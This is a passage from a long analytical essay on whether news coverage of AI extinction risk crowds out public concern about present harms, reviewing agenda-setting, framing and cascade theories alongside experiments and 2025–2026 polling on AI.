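Most early agenda-setting studies rested on the untested assumption that issues compete for limited attention. Zhu made this assumption explicit and tried to measure the competition. Like Hilgartner and Bosk, whom he cites, he started from limits on capacity. A network newscast in 1992 had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* usually carried about eight. Cable channels had added airtime, but he saw little evidence that they had added issues. He considered the audience's limited capacity the most fundamental constraint. Even when survey respondents could name as many important issues as they liked, they named no more than four or five on average.

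In Zhu's model, stories about an issue recruit people who were worried about something else, and stories about rival issues lure them away again:

**Change in P = b × sum of (M × Q) − c × sum of (N × P)**

P is the share of the public most concerned about the main issue, and Q is the share most concerned about a rival issue. M is the number of news stories about the main issue, and N is the number about the rival. The values on the right side of the equation come from the previous period, and the sums run over all the rivals. The constants b and c measure how strongly coverage draws people to the main issue and away from it.

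Suppose, using invented numbers and only two worries, that 10 percent of people name extinction as their main worry about AI and 30 percent name bias. Newspapers run 20 stories a week on extinction and 10 on bias, and both constants are 0.01. Extinction gains 0.01 × 20 × 30 = 6 percentage points from bias and loses 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1 point to it, so it rises to 15 percent while bias falls to 25. A week later the same coverage produces a gain of only 3.5 points, because fewer people are left to switch to extinction and more can switch away. The two worries eventually settle at about 27 and 13 percent, the same two-to-one ratio as the stories. So even in a strictly zero-sum model, lopsided coverage doesn't drive concern about bias to zero.

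Zhu tested the model on the three issues that Americans most often named as the country's biggest problem between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession. He combined 16 national polls with weekly counts of stories from the *Times* front page and three network newscasts.

| News about | Did it draw people away from another worry? |
|---|---|
| The deficit | Yes, from the war |
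| The war | Yes, from the deficit |
| The deficit | No, concern about the recession rose |
| The war | No, concern about the recession rose |
| The recession | Possibly from the deficit, but the effect was not statistically significant |
| The recession | Possibly from the war, but the effect was not statistically significant |

The deficit and the war clearly competed for public attention. War news drew attention after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August and again as fighting approached, while deficit news did so around the government shutdown in October. Zhu counts four of the six relationships as competitive and concludes that competition is the norm. That overstates the results, because only two of the four were significant, and two other significant results went the opposite way.

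The two exceptions matter most for AI. Zhu attributes them to reporters covering the war or the deficit, who often speculated about damage to the economy and so gave people a reason to worry about the recession too. A story about AI escaping human control could raise concern about jobs in the same way if it also mentions jobs. If Zhu is right, whether one worry crowds out another depends partly on what the articles say, so two newspapers could run the same number of extinction stories and have different effects.

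Zhu's data were also limited. The three issues made up only 40 percent of the answers in the polls, and he had to assume that people moved only among those three. He filled the gaps between polls with straight lines, so many of his 48 weekly values are estimates. Because he had only totals for the public, he couldn't see whether any individual had switched from one worry to another, a problem he acknowledges.

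Three decades later, Zhu returned to the question with much more data. *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022) used Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020 and found that issues mostly compete for the public's attention, though some rise together, and that the balance between the two hadn't changed. Issues involving "materialistic" values, roughly economic and physical security, were more likely to compete, while those involving "postmaterialistic" values, such as rights and quality of life, were more likely to rise together. This would suggest that worries about AI causing extinction and job loss, which look like security issues, are more likely to compete, and that worries about privacy and discrimination, which look like rights issues, are more likely to rise together. The finding doesn't clearly predict whether extinction competes with bias, which is the pairing critics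 argue about.

Gallup also asks people to name the *most* important problem. Someone who worries about ten things still has to pick one, so the wording creates some competition between issues. Zhu was also involved in much of the supporting research. According to CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022), a notice from the research centre he directs, he and his colleagues replicated issue competition on social media in 2013 and added cooperation to the theory a year later.

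### When people hear both sides

Classic framing experiments gave each group a single frame, but in politics people often hear opposing frames. *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), by Dennis Chong and James Druckman, tested what happens then. Chong and Druckman first had people rate how persuasive various arguments were on issues including a proposal to limit urban growth. They then gave other participants different combinations of these arguments. A strong argument for the proposal was that it would preserve open space, and a strong argument against it was that it would raise the cost of housing.

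Participants who read only one strong argument moved towards it. Those who read strong arguments on both sides ended up with opinions close to those of people who had read neither. Repetition mattered much less than strength. A weak argument had little effect even when participants read it twice, and could backfire when they also read a strong opposing one.

This counts against a simple form of the crowding-out claim, that the most frequent frame wins. If Chong and Druckman are right, one good article about liability could offset several weaker ones about extinction for a person who reads them all. But a policy that nobody argues for gains nothing when opposing arguments cancel out. Someone who reads a strong case for a pause and a strong case for building quickly may return to her original opinion of both, and still have no opinion on outside audits. So the two-camp frame could leave intermediate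 policies without support even if neither camp persuades anyone.

Chong and Druckman found a limit to their own result. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), they separated the competing messages by days or weeks instead of presenting them together, and many participants gave most weight to whichever they had seen last. Coxon's warning dominated the news for several days before most of the articles calling it a sales pitch came out. A person who read both could easily have ended the month more sceptical than she began it, but might have ended it more worried if the order had been reversed.

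The experiments also ensure that everyone sees both sides, whereas someone who gets her news from a single outlet may never see a reply. She is closer to the participants in the older one-frame studies. Even the effects in those studies are modest in some respects. Amsalem and Zoizner (2022), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled well over 100 political framing experiments and found medium-sized effects on attitudes but negligible effects on behaviour, so an article that makes someone more favourable to a pause may not lead her to call her senator about it.

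### What people are willing to say

Opinions can also disappear because people don't always say what they think. Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, who ran a German polling institute, argued in *The Spiral of Silence* (1974) that most people fear isolation and constantly judge which opinions are gaining ground. Those who think their side is losing keep quiet, which makes it look smaller than it is and persuades more of its members to keep quiet. News coverage matters because people rely partly on it to judge which opinions are gaining ground.

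Her evidence came from German surveys in the early 1970s. Interviewers asked people whether they would want to talk to a stranger who raised a controversial subject on a five-hour train journey. People who believed their own opinion was winning were generally more willing to talk. She also found a hard core who would speak up whatever others thought.

Other researchers have had trouble finding more than a small effect. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018) combined 66 studies and found a correlation of about 0.1 between how much support people think their opinion has and how willing they are to express it. The perceived climate of opinion therefore accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in that willingness. A small effect could still add up if it repeats, but most studies measured it only once, so they couldn't observe a spiral. In *Observing the “spiral” in the spiral of silence*,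 Matthes surveyed people three times about unemployment and found some support for the idea that expression changes as the perceived climate does.

If a spiral of silence were at work on AI, people who preferred audits to a pause would keep that view but stop mentioning it. Their support would still show up in an anonymous survey or a secret ballot. There was little sign of this silence in the opinion pages of September 2026, where many writers called the extinction warnings a sales pitch. But columnists are paid to disagree, and an employee might be more careful about doing so over lunch with colleagues.

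*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) also attributes the spread of beliefs about risk to fear of disapproval, along with ignorance. Lichtenberg borrowed its theory to explain the reach of Coxon's post. Most people know little about most risks, so they judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind (the "availability heuristic") and by what other people seem to believe. Even if everyone is rational, each person who repeats a claim makes it easier for the next person to recall and believe, and eventually riskier to deny.

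Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a site where a chemical company had buried over 21,000 tons of waste. The canal overflowed in 1976, and local papers reported burnt children and black sludge. The federal Environmental Protection Agency said the water was safe. The local health department cited studies that found no sign of leukaemia, but its unexplained tables of numbers reassured nobody. In 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, started going door to door. She later took an adult's coffin and a child's coffin to the state capitol to keep the story in the news. They call people like her "availability entrepreneurs".

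New York's governor, who was fighting for re-election, then agreed to move 239 families, and President Carter declared an emergency. In 1980 someone leaked a study that reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents before other scientists had reviewed it, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page. Carter then ordered 700 more families relocated. That year, with 80 percent of Americans in favour of prompt action on abandoned waste sites, Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided for $1.6 billion in spending over five years. Kuran and Sunstein report that later studies discredited the chromosome research and found no abnormal health trends among residents.

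They also describe a form of crowding out, the "unavailability cascade", in which evidence of safety becomes less available as claims of danger become more so. They imagine a resident who at first thinks the press is overreacting and finds neighbours who agree. The neighbours gradually stop saying so, she reads fewer sceptical articles, and she begins to wonder whether she has missed something obvious. Eventually she joins those warning of danger, which makes it harder for the remaining sceptics to hold out.

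In this story, doubts about the danger itself disappear. That supports the panic claim, that alarm suppresses calm assessment, more than the distraction hypothesis. Fear of one danger may even spread to similar ones, because people judge new events by their resemblance to old disasters. Commentators compared Love Canal to the Vietnam War, and campaigners then described other toxic spills as "new Love Canals". News that AI agents had hacked a company might similarly make people more afraid of AI in banks or hospitals.

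In *Availability Cascades*, Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist whose manifesto mocked AI's critics, calls the theory the most important idea he has encountered in 20 years. His praise appears below a quotation from H. L. Mencken about politicians who frighten the public with mostly imaginary hobgoblins. But Kuran and Sunstein say that cascades can spread true claims as well as false ones, and can do a great deal of good. Their examples include the struggle for black civil rights and the sudden fall of communism. They also say that businesses start cascades, for instance by publicising a few enormous damages awards to build support for limits on lawsuits.

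Their account of how silence can hide a serious danger fits Coxon's version of events fairly well. If people who warn about global warming get a reputation as fanatics, others who share their fears will keep quiet, and an activist who breaks the silence benefits everyone. Coxon says such private fear was common in the AI industry. A critic can describe the response to his post as a self-reinforcing scare. The theory is compatible with both descriptions, so calling something an availability cascade doesn't show that the underlying fear is mistaken.

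This flexibility is a weakness in a scientific theory. Kuran and Sunstein admit that they can't determine exactly why some cases depart from the pattern more than others, and that tiny accidents may decide the outcome. Heavy coverage of AIDS in the 1980s, for example, didn't stop many gay men from having unprotected sex. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) objected in *Fear of Democracy*, a review of Sunstein's later work, that people filter information about risk through their cultural values, which is why Americans have disagreed about guns and nuclear power for decades instead of converging on one view. Kuran and Sunstein can partly answer this with "local" cascades, which stay within a region or a political group.

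Even Love Canal is less clear-cut than it appeared in 1999. *Reproductive Outcomes among Former Love Canal Residents* (Austin et al., 2011) found more premature births than expected among women who had lived there. The EPA had also begun drafting an ambitious law on waste sites before the 1978 coverage started. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge this earlier drafting and argue only that the publicity was crucial to getting the law passed.

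### Who changes their mind

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) explains why the same coverage can affect some people and not others. A message has to reach someone before it can persuade her, and then she has to accept it:

**Chance of changing one's mind = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received**

The chance that a person receives a message and the chance that they accept it often move in opposite directions. People who know a lot about politics follow the news and receive more messages, but they are also better at recognising a message that conflicts with their party or values. People who know little about politics receive fewer messages but are more likely to accept the ones they hear.

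The table uses invented numbers for a message that goes against the audience's political loyalties, such as a warning about AI that the other party's leaders have taken up. The last two columns show the results if the parties have sent no clear cues, so that everyone who receives the message is equally likely to accept it.

| Political awareness | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting, clear cues | Chance of change, clear cues | Chance of accepting, no cues | Chance of change, no cues |
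|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

When parties give clear cues, moderately aware people change their opinions most, because they pay enough attention to hear the warning but not enough to pick up their party's cue to reject it. The most aware people change theirs least. Without cues, people differ only in whether they hear the warning, so the most aware change their opinions most.

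Zaller's best-known evidence comes from the Vietnam War. In 1964, when most leaders in both parties backed American policy, support was highest among the most politically aware people, including liberals. By 1970 the leaders had split. The most aware liberals and conservatives had also moved far apart, while less aware liberals and conservatives differed much less.

He thinks that most people carry a mixture of considerations rather than finished opinions, and answer a survey question with whatever comes to mind. If so, coverage of one issue could crowd another out of their answers. If a person has four considerations about biased AI and one about extinction, and answers with one of them at random, she'll mention bias 80 percent of the time. After she picks up five more about extinction, she'll mention bias only 40 percent of the time, although she has forgotten nothing and cares about it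 as much as before. A survey of people like her would record a sharp fall in concern about bias, which might reverse once the extinction stories had faded from memory.

Researchers rarely observe reception and acceptance separately. They usually infer both from knowledge tests and changes in opinion, and different combinations can fit the same result. A 30 percent chance of change could come from a message that reached 60 percent of people and persuaded half of them, or from one that reached 30 percent and persuaded them all. Zaller also treats opinion as flowing mainly from political leaders to the public. In a 2012 essay, *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, he conceded that his book had neglected the organised groups that make demands on parties.

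For AI, the party cues were still muddled in September 2026, with Cruz and Sanders both alarmed and Trump dismissive, so Zaller's model predicts that the coverage mostly moved people who already followed politics closely. That could change quickly if Democratic leaders started endorsing the warnings and Republican leaders united in rejecting them. If highly aware Democrats then accepted the warnings 90 percent of the time and highly aware Republicans 10 percent of the time, their chances of changing their minds would be 0.81 and 0.09. With equal numbers in each party, the average would be 0.45, the same as without any cues, so a poll that didn't separate the parties wouldn't show the split.

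## Do news frames change the public's fears and policy preferences on AI?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the most direct test of the distraction hypothesis, a set of three online experiments from 2024. In them, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw headlines about AI and then rated its dangers. Extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently make them less concerned about present harms. Polls from around September 2026 mostly fit that result, although few pollsters had asked the same question before and after Coxon's resignation.

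### Five headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi compared four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers took the headlines from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same style.

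Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures:

- Capability: how likely AI is to cause the outcome, or to be capable of causing it.
- Likelihood: how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- Impact: how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants and used only the capability measure. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this measure might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so they measured the two separately in Study 2, in May, with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Study 3, in June, used all three measures with 4,800 Americans.

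| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

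The effect on existential harm is modest. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in every 100 moving up one point and the rest not moving. When participants in Study 3 rated the same thing on a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, which wasn't significant after adjustment for the number of tests.

That adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. If the headlines had no effect on anything, three or four tests would still probably pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. Hoes and Gilardi therefore also report a stricter P-value for each result.

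The critics' best support comes from Study 2, where reading about extinction lowered people's ratings of how much present harms would matter if they happened by 0.42. The adjusted P-value was 0.051, but missing the usual limit of 0.05 by 0.001 is a poor reason to dismiss the finding. Study 3 is a better reason for doubt. It had more participants and found a small rise, and its published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A fall as large as the one in Study 2 is well outside that range.

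Still, Study 3 differed from Study 2. It had no British participants, and each person rated every statement instead of only one of each kind. Someone who rates bias and extinction side by side may try harder to be consistent.

Even within Study 2, the headlines seem to have had opposite effects on the two halves of the worry. Imagine a person who would have rated both the likelihood and the impact of present harms at 7. After the average changes, she'd rate the likelihood at 7.36 and the impact at 6.58. Multiplying the two gives a crude measure of expected harm, which would fall from 49 to 48.4, or hardly at all. (The rise in likelihood was statistically weaker than the fall in impact, so this shouldn't carry much weight.)

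In Study 3, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took the question literally, since human extinction would presumably have a greater impact than biased software. They may not have believed in the extinction scenarios enough to imagine them properly, or they may have given high ratings to anything that sounded serious.

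### What a single exposure leaves out

Critics of extinction coverage are concerned with months of stories, but Hoes and Gilardi measured reactions to five headlines immediately after people read them. A small effect could build up with repetition or disappear by the next day. Their participants had also lived through the 2023 coverage of the pause letter and the extinction statement. If that coverage had already distracted people, it would have distracted the control group too, and the experiment would not have detected the effect.

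Another difficulty is that the control group read nothing, so comparing it with the extinction group measures the effect of adding extinction stories to a person's reading. But critics also complain that extinction stories replace stories about bias. A better test of that complaint would compare people who read five extinction headlines with people who read five about present harms. Suppose that concern about bias is 7.0 in the control group, 7.0 after extinction headlines and 7.5 after headlines about bias. Extinction headlines wouldn't have reduced concern about bias, but a newspaper that switched from bias to extinction would leave its readers half a point less concerned about bias than if it hadn't switched.

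Separate ratings may also be the wrong way to look for competition. A participant might rate bias 8 and extinction 5, then read the headlines and raise extinction to 9 while leaving bias at 8. By this measure, the headlines haven't distracted her from bias. But if asked which problem Congress should deal with first, she would now say extinction instead of bias. Zhu's zero-sum model of public attention is about this kind of choice between issues, so these results don't refute it.

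The experiments also mostly measured fears, while the argument over crowding out is about policies. Study 2 asked about support for AI governance, and the project included a petition for responsible AI development, but the article reports results only for capability, likelihood and impact. A person could remain just as afraid of bias but shift her support from audits to a pause.

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction quickly makes people dismiss present harms. In Study 1, extinction headlines made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing immediate harm too, as the reinforcement claim predicts, though the effect was weaker in Study 3.

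### Messages that would make people act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a test from October 2025, compared 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of the 1,063 American participants answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly selected messages and had to choose the most and the least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind.

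This method, called maximum difference scaling, ranks messages. If people see a message 100 times and choose it as the best 40 times and the worst 10 times, its net score is 30. A message chosen equally often as best and worst scores zero.

Messages about jobs did best on average, and messages about children also did very well. Messages about weapons had modest success, and those about existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst in all demographic groups, but in the results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second-worst in some other groups.

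The ranking is much more informative about which arguments people prefer than about how many people any of them would persuade. An argument could persuade many people and still rank last if the others persuaded more. Each theme's score also depends on only a few sentences. Mental health did badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, and without it the theme's average was zero. Extinction might also have scored higher or lower with three differently worded messages.

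Nobody in the message test had to sign or send anything. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job's future with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. So the jobs theme may be less useful for getting people to write to Congress than its winning score suggests.

Trippenbach and colleagues are arguing for a communication strategy. They consider catastrophic risk from AI real and want rules to reduce it, but think that warning about extinction is a poor way to get the public to demand those rules. They reason that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to dangers that nobody has experienced. They admit that they inferred these explanations from research on other subjects and haven't tested them on AI.

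They propose instead to campaign on children and jobs, then use the public's anger to push for testing before release, independent audits, liability and transparency. A law requiring these measures in response to chatbots and teenage suicide could also help with catastrophic risks. They cite Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and rose in August 2025 with news of a 16-year-old's suicide.

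This reverses the distraction hypothesis, because here present harms draw attention to policies that people worried about extinction want. Trippenbach and colleagues also recognize that lawmakers might respond to a campaign about children only with age limits for chatbots. A present-harms frame would then have crowded out audits and liability, a possibility that most versions of the distraction hypothesis don't consider.

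Less than a year later, Coxon's thread about extinction drew over 100 million views. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people turn away from extinction messages, though it doesn't show that such messages make people act.

### The same questions before and after September 2026

Polls can't isolate the effect of news coverage as an experiment can, but they measure opinion as people encounter real news over months. The most useful ones repeat a question word for word. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that such long-run, comparable data on AI is rare. The table lists repeated questions, and only the first two have results from September 2026.

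| Pollster and answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end humanity | Liberals 42%, conservatives 45% (2023) | Liberals 61%, conservatives 44% (September 2026) |
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
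| Annenberg: government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) |
| Annenberg: AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |
| Annenberg: oppose new data centres in my area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |

The Quinnipiac question is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of the September coverage. In March, 34 percent of people expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three weeks after Coxon resigned, found 34 percent again. Expectations of harm fell by two points, too little to mean much. So the biggest wave of extinction news so far seems to have barely changed what people expect from AI in their own lives. This fits the experiments,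 although the question combines every kind of everyday harm and could miss a shift in worry from, say, privacy to jobs.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that fear of extinction has risen 19 points among liberals since 2023 and barely changed among conservatives. The rise spans nearly three years of news, so Coxon can't explain much of it. YouGov (2025) had already found the same fear increasing after March 2025.

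The surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center all predate Coxon's post. In the spring, majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the spring survey with one from the summer, four months later. Because 1,241 people took part in both, the researchers could check whether individuals had changed their minds. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, but opinions of AI in general and of the government's record on it didn't change significantly.

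People can thus apparently become much angrier about one part of the AI industry without becoming more pessimistic about AI as a whole. The shift also happened before extinction returned to the headlines, which supports Lichtenberg's account that the public was already annoyed when Coxon posted. Other surveys from before September also suggest this. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who felt angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. According to Gallup (2026), the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 percent in a year.

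News may not be the main influence on these attitudes. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 54 percent of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29 percent of frequent users. The center found that the gap remained after adjusting for party, age, education and several other characteristics, and that hands-on use mattered rather than exposure. People who dislike AI may avoid using it, so the gap doesn't show that using AI makes people more favourable. Still, by 2026 most Americans had more than news coverage on which to base their views.

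### Questions that only look the same

With so few repeated questions, it is tempting to make a trend out of different ones. Consider these four results from 2026:

| Poll | Statement | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% |
| The Argument, May–June | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, September | At least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
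| Quinnipiac, September | Concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The polls in the last three rows asked different questions, so the near tripling over the summer may not mean that fear of extinction grew. Saying that AI "could potentially threaten" survival is a much weaker claim than saying extinction is likely. A person who puts the risk at 5 percent might answer no to The Argument's question and yes to Quinnipiac's. YouGov's March question didn't mention AI, so people may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

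Headlines add to the confusion. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covered the Politico poll, which asked how big the chance of destruction was and found 17 percent of respondents almost certain of it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) covered The Argument's poll, in which a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but didn't put AI among their two most important issues. Neither poll measured terror, and voters can care about extinction while worrying more about other issues, such as rent. Yet a reader who saw both headlines would conclude that Americans had gone from indifference to terror in under four months.

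Polls on the same subject can be hard to compare if they allow different answers. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 percent thought so. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 64 percent in a late September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In the Pew survey, 16 percent of people said they weren't sure, while the reported answers in the AP-NORC poll (too fast, about right and too slow) add up to 99 percent. The share who think AI is moving too fast seems almost unchanged if we count Pew's unsure people, but seems to fall 11 points, from 75 percent, if we leave them out. Neither comparison is sound, because nobody knows how the unsure people would have answered if pressed.

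The same caution applies to polls on whether AI does "more harm than good". Semafor reports that nearly four in ten Americans in the Gallup survey thought it did, well below Quinnipiac's 55 percent in March. But Quinnipiac asks people to predict AI's effect on their day-to-day lives rather than judge what AI does now.

Support for a pause varies just as much. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) poll, just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proved safe. In the Politico poll, 48 percent agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify a pause. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated. This lower figure doesn't show that support had halved, because Quinnipiac's four options included slowing down, which 47 percent chose.

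If a pollster asks only whether to pause AI or carry on, people who want something in between have to pick a side, and the published figures will show a country split in two, as the two-camp frame describes it. When pollsters offer a middle option, many people choose it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published ten days after Coxon's post, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

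The wish to slow AI development also predates that month's alarm. A memo from the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) cites an August 2023 poll in which 72 percent of voters preferred slowing it, and a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66 percent of Americans thought it needed to slow. The wordings differ, so these figures don't form a trend either, but both polls found large majorities well before Coxon resigned.

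### China and party loyalty

The race frame doesn't seem to have persuaded most Americans that AI should develop faster. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, voters had to choose between developing AI carefully to manage risks and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about eight in ten chose the careful approach. Similarly, in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77 percent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right, even if breakthroughs came later. As Axios describes it, this second question set speed against mistakes and didn't mention China.

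The difference between the two results can't be read as the effect of mentioning China, because the questions had different wording, respondents and dates, and few people will say they oppose being careful. A proper test would give half of a sample the Fox question and the other half the same question without China. If 20 percent of the first half and 12 percent of the second chose speed, mentioning China would have raised support for speed by about eight percentage points.

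People can also want the United States to lead in AI and want development to slow down. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 43 percent of Americans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, while 36 percent thought China was ahead and 12 percent thought the United States was. Yet in the AP-NORC poll three months later, only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly under half of adults in that poll considered competing with China a high priority for the government, far fewer than wanted it to keep AI under human control. The race frame may influence officials more than voters.

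Party differences depend a good deal on the question:

| Poll in September 2026 | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate chance AI destroys humanity (Politico) | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| AI is advanced enough to justify a pause (Politico) | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| AI risks are very serious (Economist/YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 points |

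The last figures come from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Zaller's model predicts gaps like these once party leaders take clear and opposite positions, and Trump had dismissed the warnings by then. But Democrats may have worried more because they distrusted the administration in charge of AI policy, regardless of what anyone had said about extinction. A researcher could separate the two explanations by describing the same proposal to everyone and randomly varying which party's leaders are said to support it.

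Over half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, whatever cues they were getting. Party loyalty may affect opinion on AI less than on older issues because neither party has much credibility on it. When AP-NORC asked which party people trusted more to handle AI, 23 percent said the Democrats, 21 percent said the Republicans and 39 percent said neither.

### Support for several policies at once

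The clearest sign of crowding out among the public would be people who wanted to stop or slow AI losing interest in other measures. The September polls suggest that they hadn't. Even without individual answers, the overall percentages are enough to calculate the minimum overlap between two groups. If 86 percent of people support one policy, only 14 percent don't, so if 77 percent support another, at least 63 percent must support both.

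| Poll | One answer | Another answer | Least possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Require independent safety standards: 86% | Slow or stop AI development: 77% | 63% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Keep AI under human control: about 80% | Protect workers: about 80% | About 60% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Slow, heavily regulated development: 73% | Immediate pause: 64% | 37% |

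The figures in the last row deserve some suspicion because they come from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause. Quinnipiac's results in the first row are harder to dismiss. Even among the 30 percent who wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, more than half must also have supported independent standards. Quinnipiac had also asked whether people would support those standards even if they slowed AI down.

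The AP-NORC row bears most directly on the distraction hypothesis. In the last week of September, after more than two weeks of argument over extinction, about as many Americans thought it was extremely or very important to protect workers as to keep AI under human control. Quinnipiac also found that 52 percent of people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about AI agents doing so on their own. Without an earlier reading, we can't tell whether that 33 percent had grown, but the warnings about rogue AI clearly hadn't displaced other concerns.

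These overlaps call for caution because it is easy to agree with a poll question. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 91 percent called it important to establish "guardrails" for AI, a word that can mean anything from a voluntary code to a ban. Hardly any of these questions required people to rank one policy against another. Someone can therefore approve of audits, liability, job protection and a slowdown in a ten-minute survey without deciding which should come first, as a legislature must.

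The public may not insist on any of these policies. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. Of the 27 percent who thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct, more than nine in ten did not name it as a top issue. The poll predates September, and the 6 percent figure may have risen since. If it is still near that level, a senator who ignored all of these policies would lose few votes for doing so.

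## Do mass-opinion theories fit a field dominated by experts?

If few voters would punish a senator for ignoring AI, voters may not be deciding AI policy. Agenda setting, Zaller's model and the other theories of mass opinion explain what ordinary people think, mostly about subjects such as wars and elections, on which nearly everyone has a view. Few people have a view on how much computing power should bring a model under a law, or on what an outside auditor should test. Specialists, companies and officials settle most questions like these, so a frame could change millions of people's minds without affecting any bill, or affect a bill without changing how anyone votes.

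Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013), in *A Failure to Communicate*, complain that researchers who study how the media affect the public rarely check whether those effects go on to affect policy. They also cite evidence that policy affects opinion. When policy becomes more liberal, the public tends to become more conservative, and vice versa. So if Congress passed strict AI rules and support for regulation then fell, a researcher who looked only at newspapers and polls might wrongly attribute the drop to positive AI coverage.

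### Decisions without an audience

The political scientist William Gormley thought that the politics of regulation depended on how much the public cares about an issue and how hard the issue is to understand. Gormley (1986), in *Regulatory Issue Networks in a Federal System*, named four patterns:

| | Simple issue | Complex issue |
|---|---|---|
| High salience | Hearing room politics | Operating room politics |
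| Low salience | Street-level politics | Board room politics |

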